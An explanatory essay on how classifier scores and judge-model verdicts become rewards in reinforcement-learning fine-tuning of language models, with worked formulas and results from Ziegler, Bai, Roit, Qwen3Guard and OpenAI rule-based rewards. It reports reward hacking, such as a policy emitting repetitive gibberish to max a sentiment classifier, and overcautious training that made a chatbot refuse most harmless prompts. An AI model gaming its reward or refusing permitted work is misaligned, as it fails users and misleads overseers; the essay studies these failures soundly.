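# When a fixed classifier counts as AI feedback, and why the distinction matters

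## How a model's score becomes a training signal

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers a set of prompts, another program scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version of this method, the scores are ultimately based on people's comparisons of answers. In other versions, an AI model assesses the answers, and its output is usually called "AI feedback", a term that covers two rather different things.

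*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends a fictitious app. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores this reply. Such a classifier is a fairly small model whose only task is to separate toxic text from the rest. Hugging Face's *trl documentation*, the manual for a software library that trains language models, shows how to take a reward from one that labels text "neutral" or "toxic". Definitions of toxicity vary, but Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives a typical one: a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" remark that is likely to make people leave a conversation. The wifi reply is friendly and insults nobody, so a classifier that follows this definition should give it a good score.

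Suppose a general language model scores the same reply. It receives the conversation, the reply, a second reply that refuses, and a question from Bai and colleagues' list: "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Any competent model should pick the refusal, which gives the app recommendation a low score. Both scores come from an AI, and people call both AI feedback. But a chatbot trained on the classifier's score can keep politely recommending the app, while training on the language model's choices should stop the recommendation.

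### One round of training

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The scorer is the model or program that gives each answer a number, called the reward, which the policy is trained to increase. A scorer is frozen if its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) do not change while the policy trains.

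A scorer that is frozen while the policy trains can still be updated between rounds of training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, recommend collecting a batch of human judgements, fitting the scorer to them, training the policy with the scorer frozen, then repeating the process with judgements on the new policy's outputs. A toxicity classifier that a developer downloads and never changes is frozen throughout, as is a general language model used off the shelf, so being frozen does not by itself distinguish the two.

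A round of reinforcement learning begins when the policy takes a prompt x from a dataset and generates an answer y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The scorer then takes x and y and returns one number for the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that one prompt and one answer normally make up a complete episode. In a game, by contrast, a move changes what happens next, and its reward may come much later.

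The update comes last. If the answer scored better than the policy's answers usually do, the algorithm shifts the policy's weights so as to make that answer more likely, and if it scored worse, less likely. In symbols, the change in the weights is proportional to

Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely, and Ψ measures how good the answer was compared with the average. Training repeats this over thousands of batches of prompts, sometimes millions.

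The scorer gives the policy only a number, without a reason or any indication of which sentence led to it. The same training code therefore runs unchanged whether the score came from a toxicity classifier or a general language model, which partly explains why both came to be called AI feedback.

### The penalty for drifting

With nothing to hold it back, training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring text may be gibberish. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues use, the policy trains on the penalised reward

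R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x,y) is the scorer's number. The policy gives the answer probability π(y|x), the starting model gave it ρ(y|x), and β is a positive number that the developers choose. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the deduction is about 2.3β. If the answer is less likely under the policy, the logarithm is negative and the answer gets a small bonus. The deduction is called a KL penalty because the logarithm's average over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

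Ziegler and colleagues give several purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the scorer is still valid. In their tasks on writing style, they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty, rather than the scorer, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Developers have since tried many other restraints, but Lambert still describes the KL penalty as the most popular in 2026.

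The penalised reward has an exact optimum. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π\*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, one divides by its sum over all answers, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as Z(x). The proof is short. Substituting π\* into the average penalised reward and rearranging gives

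average of R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are equal, so the average is highest when they are equal.

The ideal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, so a rare output with a very high score can dominate. Ziegler and colleagues scale their scores so that the starting model's outputs average 0 with a variance of 1. Suppose that, on this scale, ordinary polite answers score 1 and have a combined starting probability of 20 per cent, while one odd string of praise scores 3 and has a starting probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, the ratio of the odd string's probability to that of the polite answers rises by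 a factor of e²⁰, or roughly 485 million. The string ends up about 2,400 times as likely as all the polite answers together. With β at 1, the ratio rises only about sevenfold and the string's probability stays negligible.

Real training only approaches this optimum, and it can't reinforce an answer that the policy never samples. But the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy, and how the scorer rates unusual text matters a great deal. A scorer can be right about nearly everything the starting model writes and still lead the policy to write bad answers, if its few large errors are scores that are too high.

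### What the number is

Nothing in the formula depends on where r came from. What r measures, though, varies a good deal between scorers.

A classifier computes the probability that a text belongs to a class. Call the probability that a text is non-toxic p. Developers can use p itself as the reward, or they can use the log-odds,

log[p/(1 − p)]

which is the number the classifier computes just before its last step, a function called the sigmoid that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.9999 to 9.2. Probabilities crowd together near 1 while log-odds keep climbing, so a policy can go on earning reward long after the classifier is practically certain that its text is harmless. A classifier reward is a reward of this kind, which developers read off the output of a narrow pretrained classifier.

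The choice of r affects the optimal policy. If r is the log-odds and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by its odds of being non-toxic. An answer scored 0.9999 then gets a multiplier about a hundred times larger than one scored 0.99, though hardly anyone would care about the difference between the two texts. Setting β to 0.1 raises that factor of a hundred to the tenth power.

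A preference model starts from comparisons. Someone looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to give every single answer a score that accounts for the picks. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because people in their early trials found it hard to give consistent absolute marks. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

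P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the same sigmoid as in the classifier. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. To build the model, developers typically replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices in the data.

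A preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. A preference score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own, whereas log-odds of 4 from the classifier mean that it gives the text a 98 per cent probability of being non-toxic. Training can use either kind of score, even though only the classifier's has a fixed zero, because a constant added to every score cancels when one divides by Z(x) and so doesn't change the optimum.

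### The three stages of RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference model learns from human comparisons. The standard pipeline has three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to prompts, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate them. This gives the starting model ρ.
2. **Preference modelling.** The model generates two or more answers to each prompt, people pick the best, and developers train a preference model on their picks.
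3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy begins as a copy of ρ and trains on the preference model's scores, minus the KL penalty.

People do their work in the first two stages. In the third, a model supplies every score. Bai and colleagues note that even in RLHF the reward "actually comes from an AI preference model", so ordinary RLHF would count as AI feedback if the term meant only that an AI produced the reward. A more informative question is which human work an AI has taken over, and at which stage.

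In stage two, Bai and colleagues used an AI instead of people to choose between replies for harmlessness, but kept human choices for helpfulness. The AI was a judge model, a general language model that developers prompt to evaluate outputs, and it worked from written principles. Such principles are criteria in ordinary language, and they include the question of which reply is less harmful, company policies, and rubrics (checklists for marking an answer). A preference model then learned from a mix of the judge's choices and the human ones, and stage three went ahead as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, for pipelines in which an AI replaces the human who compares outputs.

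*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) introduced a shorter route, direct RLAIF, which uses no preference model. The judge model scores each output from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the rescaled score is the reward. A judge reward is any reward that comes from a judge model's verdicts under written principles, with or without a preference model.

A classifier reward also enters at stage three, but the classifier learned from texts with labels such as "toxic" and "neutral". It was often trained for another purpose, such as moderating comments, and the policy's developers adopted it afterwards. Its training doesn't require any human or AI to compare answers to the policy's prompts.

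### Three ways to describe a scorer's limits

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The difference, in Lambert's account of the broader problem of over-optimisation, is that the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right target.

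A scorer's coverage is the range of qualities and inputs it can assess reliably. For example, a classifier that detects only rudeness does not cover dangerous advice given in a friendly tone.

A scorer is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each text in a group a 90 per cent chance of being non-toxic, about nine in ten of them are.

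## Rewards from narrow pretrained classifiers

Using a pretrained classifier as the reward saves the developer a lot of work, because someone else has already labelled the training data. But the policy learns to increase whatever trait those labels recorded, so the result depends heavily on how closely that trait matches what the developer wants.

### From label to reward

*Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial in Hugging Face's manual, uses a classifier's scores as the reward, which takes a few lines of code. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.) The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, and labels text "neutral" or "toxic". The model being trained receives the first words of a text and continues it. Ordinary openings seldom lead to toxic text, so nearly every continuation would score well and the model would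 have little to learn from. The tutorial therefore trains only on openings that score above 0.3 for toxicity.

The classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each of its two labels. The neutral logit minus the toxic logit is the log-odds that the text is neutral. Hugging Face tried several rewards, including the probability of "neutral", and chose the neutral logit alone because training converged most smoothly with it. This is a slightly odd reward to maximise because a change in the text that raises both logits by 2 also raises the reward by 2, even though the classifier's probabilities stay the same.

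The tutorial trains three models, all now several generations old, and tests each on 400 toxic prompts from a dataset not used in training. The average toxicity score fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for the model with 2.7 billion parameters and from 0.163 to 0.115 for the one with 125 million, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for the largest, with 6 billion. Scores vary so much from text to text (the standard deviation is about 0.3) that chance could easily produce a drop as small as this last one in 400 samples.

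### Product reviews and happy stories

Ziegler and colleagues compared a classifier reward directly with human feedback. They wanted a language model to continue book excerpts cheerfully, adding 24 tokens to each. Before paying people to judge the continuations, they tested their method with a "mock" labeller, a small six-layer transformer they had trained, without any labelled fiction, to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive.

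With a simulated labeller, the true reward is known, so researchers can measure how well training raises it. Ziegler and colleagues simulated a person who always picks the continuation with the highest classifier score, and trained a preference model on the picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, a policy trained on that model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

They also trained the policy on the classifier's scores without the KL penalty. In the printed samples, the policy answers every excerpt with the same line: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its outputs scored about 8 on average, which means the classifier gave them a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. The classifier had seen only real reviews in training, so it wasn't trained to give gibberish low scores. When they added a bonus for varied output, the policy produced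 different gibberish.

The KL penalty discourages such text, which the classifier does not, because the starting model gives it a very low probability. Suppose that model gives each of the 24 tokens a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always writes the line then has 24 × 6.9 × β deducted from its reward, or about 17 with β at 0.1, which more than cancels a score of 8. The deduction for a fluent, cheerful sentence is far smaller.

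To compare the classifier with human feedback, Ziegler and colleagues trained a preference model on 5,000 human judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, and trained a second policy on that model's scores. Three raters then compared continuations from the two policies for each of 1,024 excerpts. The majority preferred the policy trained on human judgements to the one trained on the classifier by 77 per cent to 23 per cent.

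The roughly three-to-one result in favour of human feedback may partly reflect a difference in what the two policies were trained to produce. The classifier had learned to recognise praise for a product, which can include praise for a very sad novel. The raters had instructions to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, taking into account the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat offensive text as strongly negative. In the samples, the policy trained with the classifier has a character remark that "I thought it was a great story", and ends another continuation with "I love that story. You should read it again", while the policy trained on human feedback writes about people who smile at each other.

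The preference model was also much larger than the six-layer classifier, since it started from the full 774-million-parameter language model. Its training labels came from the same pool of raters, working under the same instructions, who later judged the contest. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows only that the policy fits those raters. Testing the method alone would require a classifier of similar size trained on labels for happy and unhappy fiction. The experiment does support the practical claim that 5,000 judgements made for a task can be more useful than a ready-made classifier for a related one.

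### Rewarding faithful summaries

A ready-made classifier can do much better when its original task is close to the new one. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) wanted summaries that assert only what the article supports. Checking for this is almost the same task as entailment classification, which estimates the probability that one passage follows from another. They took a classifier trained on a public entailment dataset and used the logarithm of its probability that the summary follows from the article as the reward.

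If p is that probability, log p can't exceed 0, unlike the log-odds, so the policy can gain little more reward once the classifier is nearly certain. Roit and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − α and the KL penalty by α, which is equivalent to setting β to α/(1 − α). With α at 0.1, the weaker of their two penalties, the ideal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by p⁹, so a summary scored at 0.5 loses a factor of 512 relative to one scored at 1. With α at 0.2, the multiplier is p⁴ and the factor is only 16.

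Most of their experiments use XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Earlier researchers had found that the articles support only about 20 per cent of these sentences, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add unsupported detail. The table gives results for an 11-billion-parameter model. The human figures are the percentage of "yes" answers when three raters judged each of 100 summaries. Attribution means that the article supports everything in the summary, and salience means that the summary covers the main points. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the summary shares with the BBC's opening sentence.

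| Training | Classifier's entailment rate (%) | Attribution (%) | Salience (%) | Conciseness (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the BBC sentences | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| Imitation, after filtering with the classifier | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 43.8 |
| Classifier reward, stronger penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 44.8 |
| Classifier reward, weaker penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 41.8 |

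With the weaker penalty, human-judged attribution roughly doubled, from 27.3 to 56.6 per cent. Filtering the training data with the same classifier gained only four points, within the margin of error, so the gain came from using the classifier as a reward. The two reinforcement-learning runs also differ in how randomly they sampled words, so the gap between them isn't due to the penalty alone. The fall in ROUGE-1 from 45.3 to 41.8, normally a bad sign, is hard to read as one here, because raters found only 23.6 per cent of the BBC's own sentences fully supported, and a faithful summary has to differ from them.

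The classifier's figure of 94.7 per cent is much higher than the raters' 56.6. The raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but they also caught real errors. In 28 of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, the fault was a local addition, usually a name, a number or a job title. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, but the article never mentioned his post. The classifier had passed most of these summaries, and training can't remove errors that the classifier misses.

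Even with a good target, the policy also has to be capable. When Roit and colleagues ran the stronger-penalty setup on a model with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference sentences, because shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The larger models' summaries changed length only slightly.

They also compared their policy with an existing RLHF model on summaries of Reddit posts. Their policy had the higher entailment rate, 99.4 per cent against 94.6, but this time the measure favoured it because entailment was also its training reward. On a separate automatic measure, which uses questions to check a summary, it led by 77.6 to 74.2. No human raters took part in this comparison.

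### Weighting several scores

An entailment score can't tell whether a summary is worth reading, and most narrow classifiers leave out something important in this way. One remedy is to add a second scorer. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained a language model to rewrite ill-tempered arguments from online debates. Their reward is a weighted sum:

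r = w · similarity + (1 − w) · appropriateness

The reward combines an appropriateness score and a similarity score, both from 0 to 1, and w sets the balance between them. The appropriateness score comes from a classifier trained on 2,191 arguments, each checked by three people for flaws such as toxic emotions. The similarity score comes from BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The researchers also subtract a KL penalty.

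Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four policies with different weights and hired five people to rewrite arguments for comparison. Other readers then compared the six versions of each argument in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank them.

| Source of the rewrite | Rewrites classed as appropriate (%) | Similarity to the original | Readers' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
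| Starting model | 62.1 | 0.62 | 4.32 |
| Rewarded for appropriateness only | 96.0 | 0.25 | 1.89 |
| Mostly for appropriateness | 93.3 | 0.36 | 2.43 |
| For both equally | 82.7 | 0.47 | 4.01 |
| Mostly for similarity | 37.3 | 0.81 | 5.15 |
| Human writers | 77.3 | 0.39 | 3.18 |

The reward weights had a large effect. The policy rewarded mostly for similarity did worse on appropriateness than the model it started from, which makes sense because an unchanged copy of a rude argument gets a perfect similarity score. Readers ranked the policy that ignored similarity first, ahead of the human writers. But nobody asked the people who wrote the original arguments. Some readers noticed that a rewrite had reversed the author's position, for instance by changing "not" to "is", and an author would probably care about that more than a reader does.

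A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. That may be acceptable for tone and similarity, but it is riskier when one of the qualities is safety.

### Safety classifiers in current post-training

Recent work often takes its reward from a guard model, a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained on more than 1.19 million examples to label text safe, controversial or unsafe. People labelled some of the examples and larger Qwen models labelled the rest by vote, so a narrow classifier's training labels may come largely from general language models.

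The Qwen Team then used the guard model to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, on harmful prompts. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the guard model labels both the chatbot's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A different, much larger Qwen model judged the results, so that the chatbot wasn't tested with the model that had supplied its reward. With the chatbot's reasoning mode turned off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5 to 99.7 per cent. But the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent, since a refusal is nearly always safe. The test set contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers both kinds, the chatbot must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts, or nearly two-thirds.

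The second version adds a preference model that scores helpfulness, and combines the scores with caps instead of weights. The reward is at most −10 for an unsafe answer and at most −5 for a refusal, while any other answer keeps its helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5.3 per cent, below their starting rate, and 86.5 per cent of answers were safe. WildGuard, another guard model, rated 98.1 per cent safe, so the two evaluators' standards evidently differ. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so the chatbot presumably learned to redirect such conversations to something harmless instead of flatly refusing.

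*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) sums two rewards from the same guard model. A safe answer earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a merely sensitive one, where complying earns another 1.0. An unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive prompt would therefore earn 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal. A general language model also checks for invented tool calls (requests to outside programs), and any answer that contains one gets a total reward of 0.

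Training can also use a guard model's probability directly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used WildGuard's probabilities to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open chatbot from Meta. The reward was 1 minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, and 1 minus the probability of a refusal on the others. Training reduced the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 28.7 per cent to 4.0 per cent in one run and 6.3 per cent in another. But the score on StrongREJECT, a second test of harmful compliance, worsened from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. On ordinary requests, a judge model preferred the trained chatbot's answers only 40 and 45 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change.

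Lee and colleagues ran more variations with Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question. In one variation, they turned the probability of harm into a 0 or a 1, and HarmBench attacks then succeeded about 16 per cent of the time in both runs, compared with 4.0 and 15.3 per cent in the two runs with the plain probability. Their training algorithm draws eight answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all eight rewards are equal. The rewards were all equal for 92 per cent of harmful prompts with the 0-or-1 reward and for 70 to 75 per cent with the probability.

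Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts brought HarmBench success down to 1.7 and 3.3 per cent and raised the preference rate to 59 and 53 per cent. The same recipe didn't restore a second chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, to its original helpfulness. A second score matters more here than in the older experiments because the KL penalty is very weak and gives little protection to qualities the classifier doesn't measure. β is 0.001, so by the formula for the ideal policy, a gain of just 0.01 in the classifier's probability multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

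Some developers use the classifier to help make training data for a reward model instead of using it to reward the policy directly. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, a content-safety classifier helps sort answers into pairs of better and worse. The better answer to a harmful prompt is the safe one, while the worse answer to a harmless prompt is a needless refusal. The reward model can learn from these pairs that refusing is sometimes a mistake, which a safety label alone doesn't record.

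Other recent scorers are narrower still, such as probes, which are tiny classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims, using rewards based on scores from probes attached to a frozen copy of the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, labeled the probes' training data, with web search to check the claims. Running the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as querying Gemini each time. A probe measures only whether a correction is sound, so the reward multiplies its score by legibility and relevance ratings from the original Gemma model, which acts as a judge.

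Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer false claims for a full system in which probes also flag doubtful claims as the model writes and pick the best of 32 attempted corrections. Of those 58 points, 10 come from the policy making fewer false claims before any correction.

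## Rewards from judge models that follow written principles

Training labels determine what a classifier measures, so changing that requires new labels. A judge model takes its criteria from its prompt, and a developer can change them by editing a few sentences. Those sentences affect the policy only through the reward, and methods differ considerably in how they convert the judge's verdicts into a reward.

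### The reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI

In Bai and colleagues' pipeline, the judge makes all its comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. They first fine-tuned a model on answers that an AI had criticised and rewritten to make them less harmful. This model writes the answers that the judge compares, and it later serves as the policy's starting point.

The model answers each prompt twice. The prompts come from "red teaming", in which people (and here also a language model) write messages meant to provoke a harmful reply. A program then randomly draws one of 16 written principles, many of which are similar. Under one of them, the judge should pick the less harmful response, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

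The judge is typically a pretrained language model that hasn't been trained as a chatbot. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". The program looks up the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as continuations and divides each by their sum. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, the label is 75 per cent for A.

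A preference model then learns from these labels. Let p be the label for A and Δ the preference model's score for A minus its score for B. The usual loss for such a "soft" label is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

which is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, or in other words when Δ = log[p/(1 − p)]. A label of 75 per cent therefore asks for a lead of about 1.1, while a label of 100 per cent rewards an ever larger lead. Soft labels worked much better for Bai and colleagues than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably, they suspect, because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

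Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge, a chatbot trained for helpfulness, reason step by step before it answered. The reasoning usually ends by stating which response is better, which pushes the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. They therefore limited every label to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that no label corresponded to a score difference of more than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, between the two responses. Without this limit, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

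The judge labelled 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness, one for each red-team prompt. Bai and colleagues mixed these with 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response, so the judge supplied about 57 per cent of the preference model's data. The preference model gives a single score that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy trained on a pool of about 1.28 million prompts, and the frozen preference model, not the judge, scored all of its responses. The preference model receives the conversation and the response but not the principles. Its training data also doesn't record which principle was used for each label, so its score reflects a blend of all 16. Bai and colleagues found that blending the principles made the preference model more robust than using a single one.

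The judge is absent from this stage, so rewording a principle has no effect until the judge has relabelled the pairs and the developers have trained a new preference model. That is still much quicker than collecting new human labels, which was one reason for the method. For example, when over-trained policies became too harsh, Bai and colleagues could respond by rewriting principles to discourage accusatory answers. The preference model can also make mistakes that the judge would not, and those mistakes affect the rewards used to train the policy.

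### Asking the judge during training

In direct RLAIF, the judge itself rates each output from 1 to 10. To turn the rating into a reward in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues look up the probability that the judge gives to each of the ten possible scores, take the weighted average

s(y|x) = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

and then rescale it to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives 60 per cent to a 7 and 40 per cent to an 8, the average is 7.4 and the reward is about 0.42. Two outputs whose likeliest score is 7 can still earn different rewards, which gives the policy something to learn from.

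The method avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A preference model normally learns from outputs of the starting policy. As training changes the policy, its outputs look less like that data, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. Retraining the preference model between rounds, as Ziegler and colleagues recommend, helps but takes time. An off-the-shelf judge has no such dataset to go stale and needs no separate rounds of labelling and training.

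The drawback is that the judge has to run on every output the policy produces in training. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues used the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. When they tested judges on pairs of summaries, this version agreed with human preferences 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the largest. If developers train a preference model instead, the judge only has to label the data once, so they can use a larger judge.

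Lee and colleagues compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using the small judge for both. People preferred the direct policy's summaries to the starting model's 74 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the other policy. When they compared the two policies' summaries, they chose the direct policy's 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain came from consulting the judge directly and from avoiding staleness, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

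Rating one output at a time may also help by avoiding order bias. Small judges tend to favour a response for its place in the pair, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. The experiment did not compare a small judge used directly with a large judge used once to train a preference model, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer with a fixed budget. The nearest evidence is that a policy trained through a preference model with the largest judge beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, close to the direct policy's 74 per cent.

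### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) objects that a company needs to enforce a far more detailed policy, covering which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what tone. It also raises the concern that a preference model loses some of this detail when it learns the policy from examples.

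The method starts from two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories within areas such as hate speech and self-harm, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly (a "hard refusal"), or decline with sympathy (a "soft refusal").

The researchers then break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". Rules rank responses by which combination of propositions is true of them. In a simplified rule for hard refusals, the ideal response includes a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, without judging the user. A refusal that scolds the user is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

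A frozen language model grades each proposition separately. Its prompt contains the relevant parts of the policy, some examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes a feature, φᵢ. Other features estimate how likely the whole response is to be ideal, less good or unacceptable, by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions involved. A hard refusal has 20 features in all.

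The total reward for a response c to a prompt p adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from an ordinary preference model, which has learned only from human judgements of helpfulness:

R(p,c) = R_helpful(p,c) + w₁φ₁(p,c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p,c)

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules rank the four, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that make the total reward follow the same ranking. For each pair of a better and a worse response, the loss is

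max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

and it falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to detailed instructions for a crime and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The weighted features then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5. A larger lead brings no further reduction in the loss, which helps keep the safety rules from drowning out the helpfulness score.

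Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The human labour went into writing the policy and the grading prompts, and the researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand to tune those prompts.

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. The first was trained only for helpfulness, the second was also trained with human ratings of safety, and the third was trained with the rule-based reward instead of those ratings. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them, and the table shows the results. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

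| Training | Responses without disallowed content (%) | Acceptable requests not refused (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rule-based chatbot has the best balance, but it is less safe than the chatbot with human ratings, and its only advantage over that chatbot is that it makes fewer needless refusals. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no disallowed content in 96.0 per cent of the rule-based chatbot's responses, compared with 99.8 per cent for the chatbot with human ratings and 69.3 per cent for the one trained only for helpfulness.

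That advantage may reflect this set of ratings as much as human feedback in general. The first chatbot trained on them refused every acceptable request in the test, because the data contained too few needless refusals with low ratings. Mu and colleagues repaired the data before running the comparison. They reasonably take the problem as a sign that it is hard to convey a policy through examples, but a better-balanced set of ratings might have narrowed the gap.

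The method also needs a strong grader. On the hand-labelled responses, the largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of the propositions correctly. A model trained with roughly 0.5 per cent as much computing power scored 74.8 per cent, and the smallest scored 43.8 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. Policies trained with weaker graders stayed about as safe, but they refused acceptable requests more often.

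### A rubric for every prompt

OpenAI's rules apply to whole categories of requests. More recent methods use a separate rubric for each prompt, so judge rewards can be used for questions where a good answer has to contain particular facts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual scoring method. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, and the judge scores each criterion 1 or 0.

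In that 2026 paper, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

with every weight counted as positive. Suppose an answer meets a criterion with weight 1.0, misses one with weight 0.7 and avoids a mistake with weight 0.9. It earns 1.9 out of 2.6, or 0.73. An empty answer would earn 0.35 just for avoiding the mistake, so the formula gives some credit for saying nothing.

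The weights in this example come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave them to essential criteria, important criteria and pitfalls. It used medical and scientific questions, about 20,000 of each. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually with a reference answer to draw on. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini.

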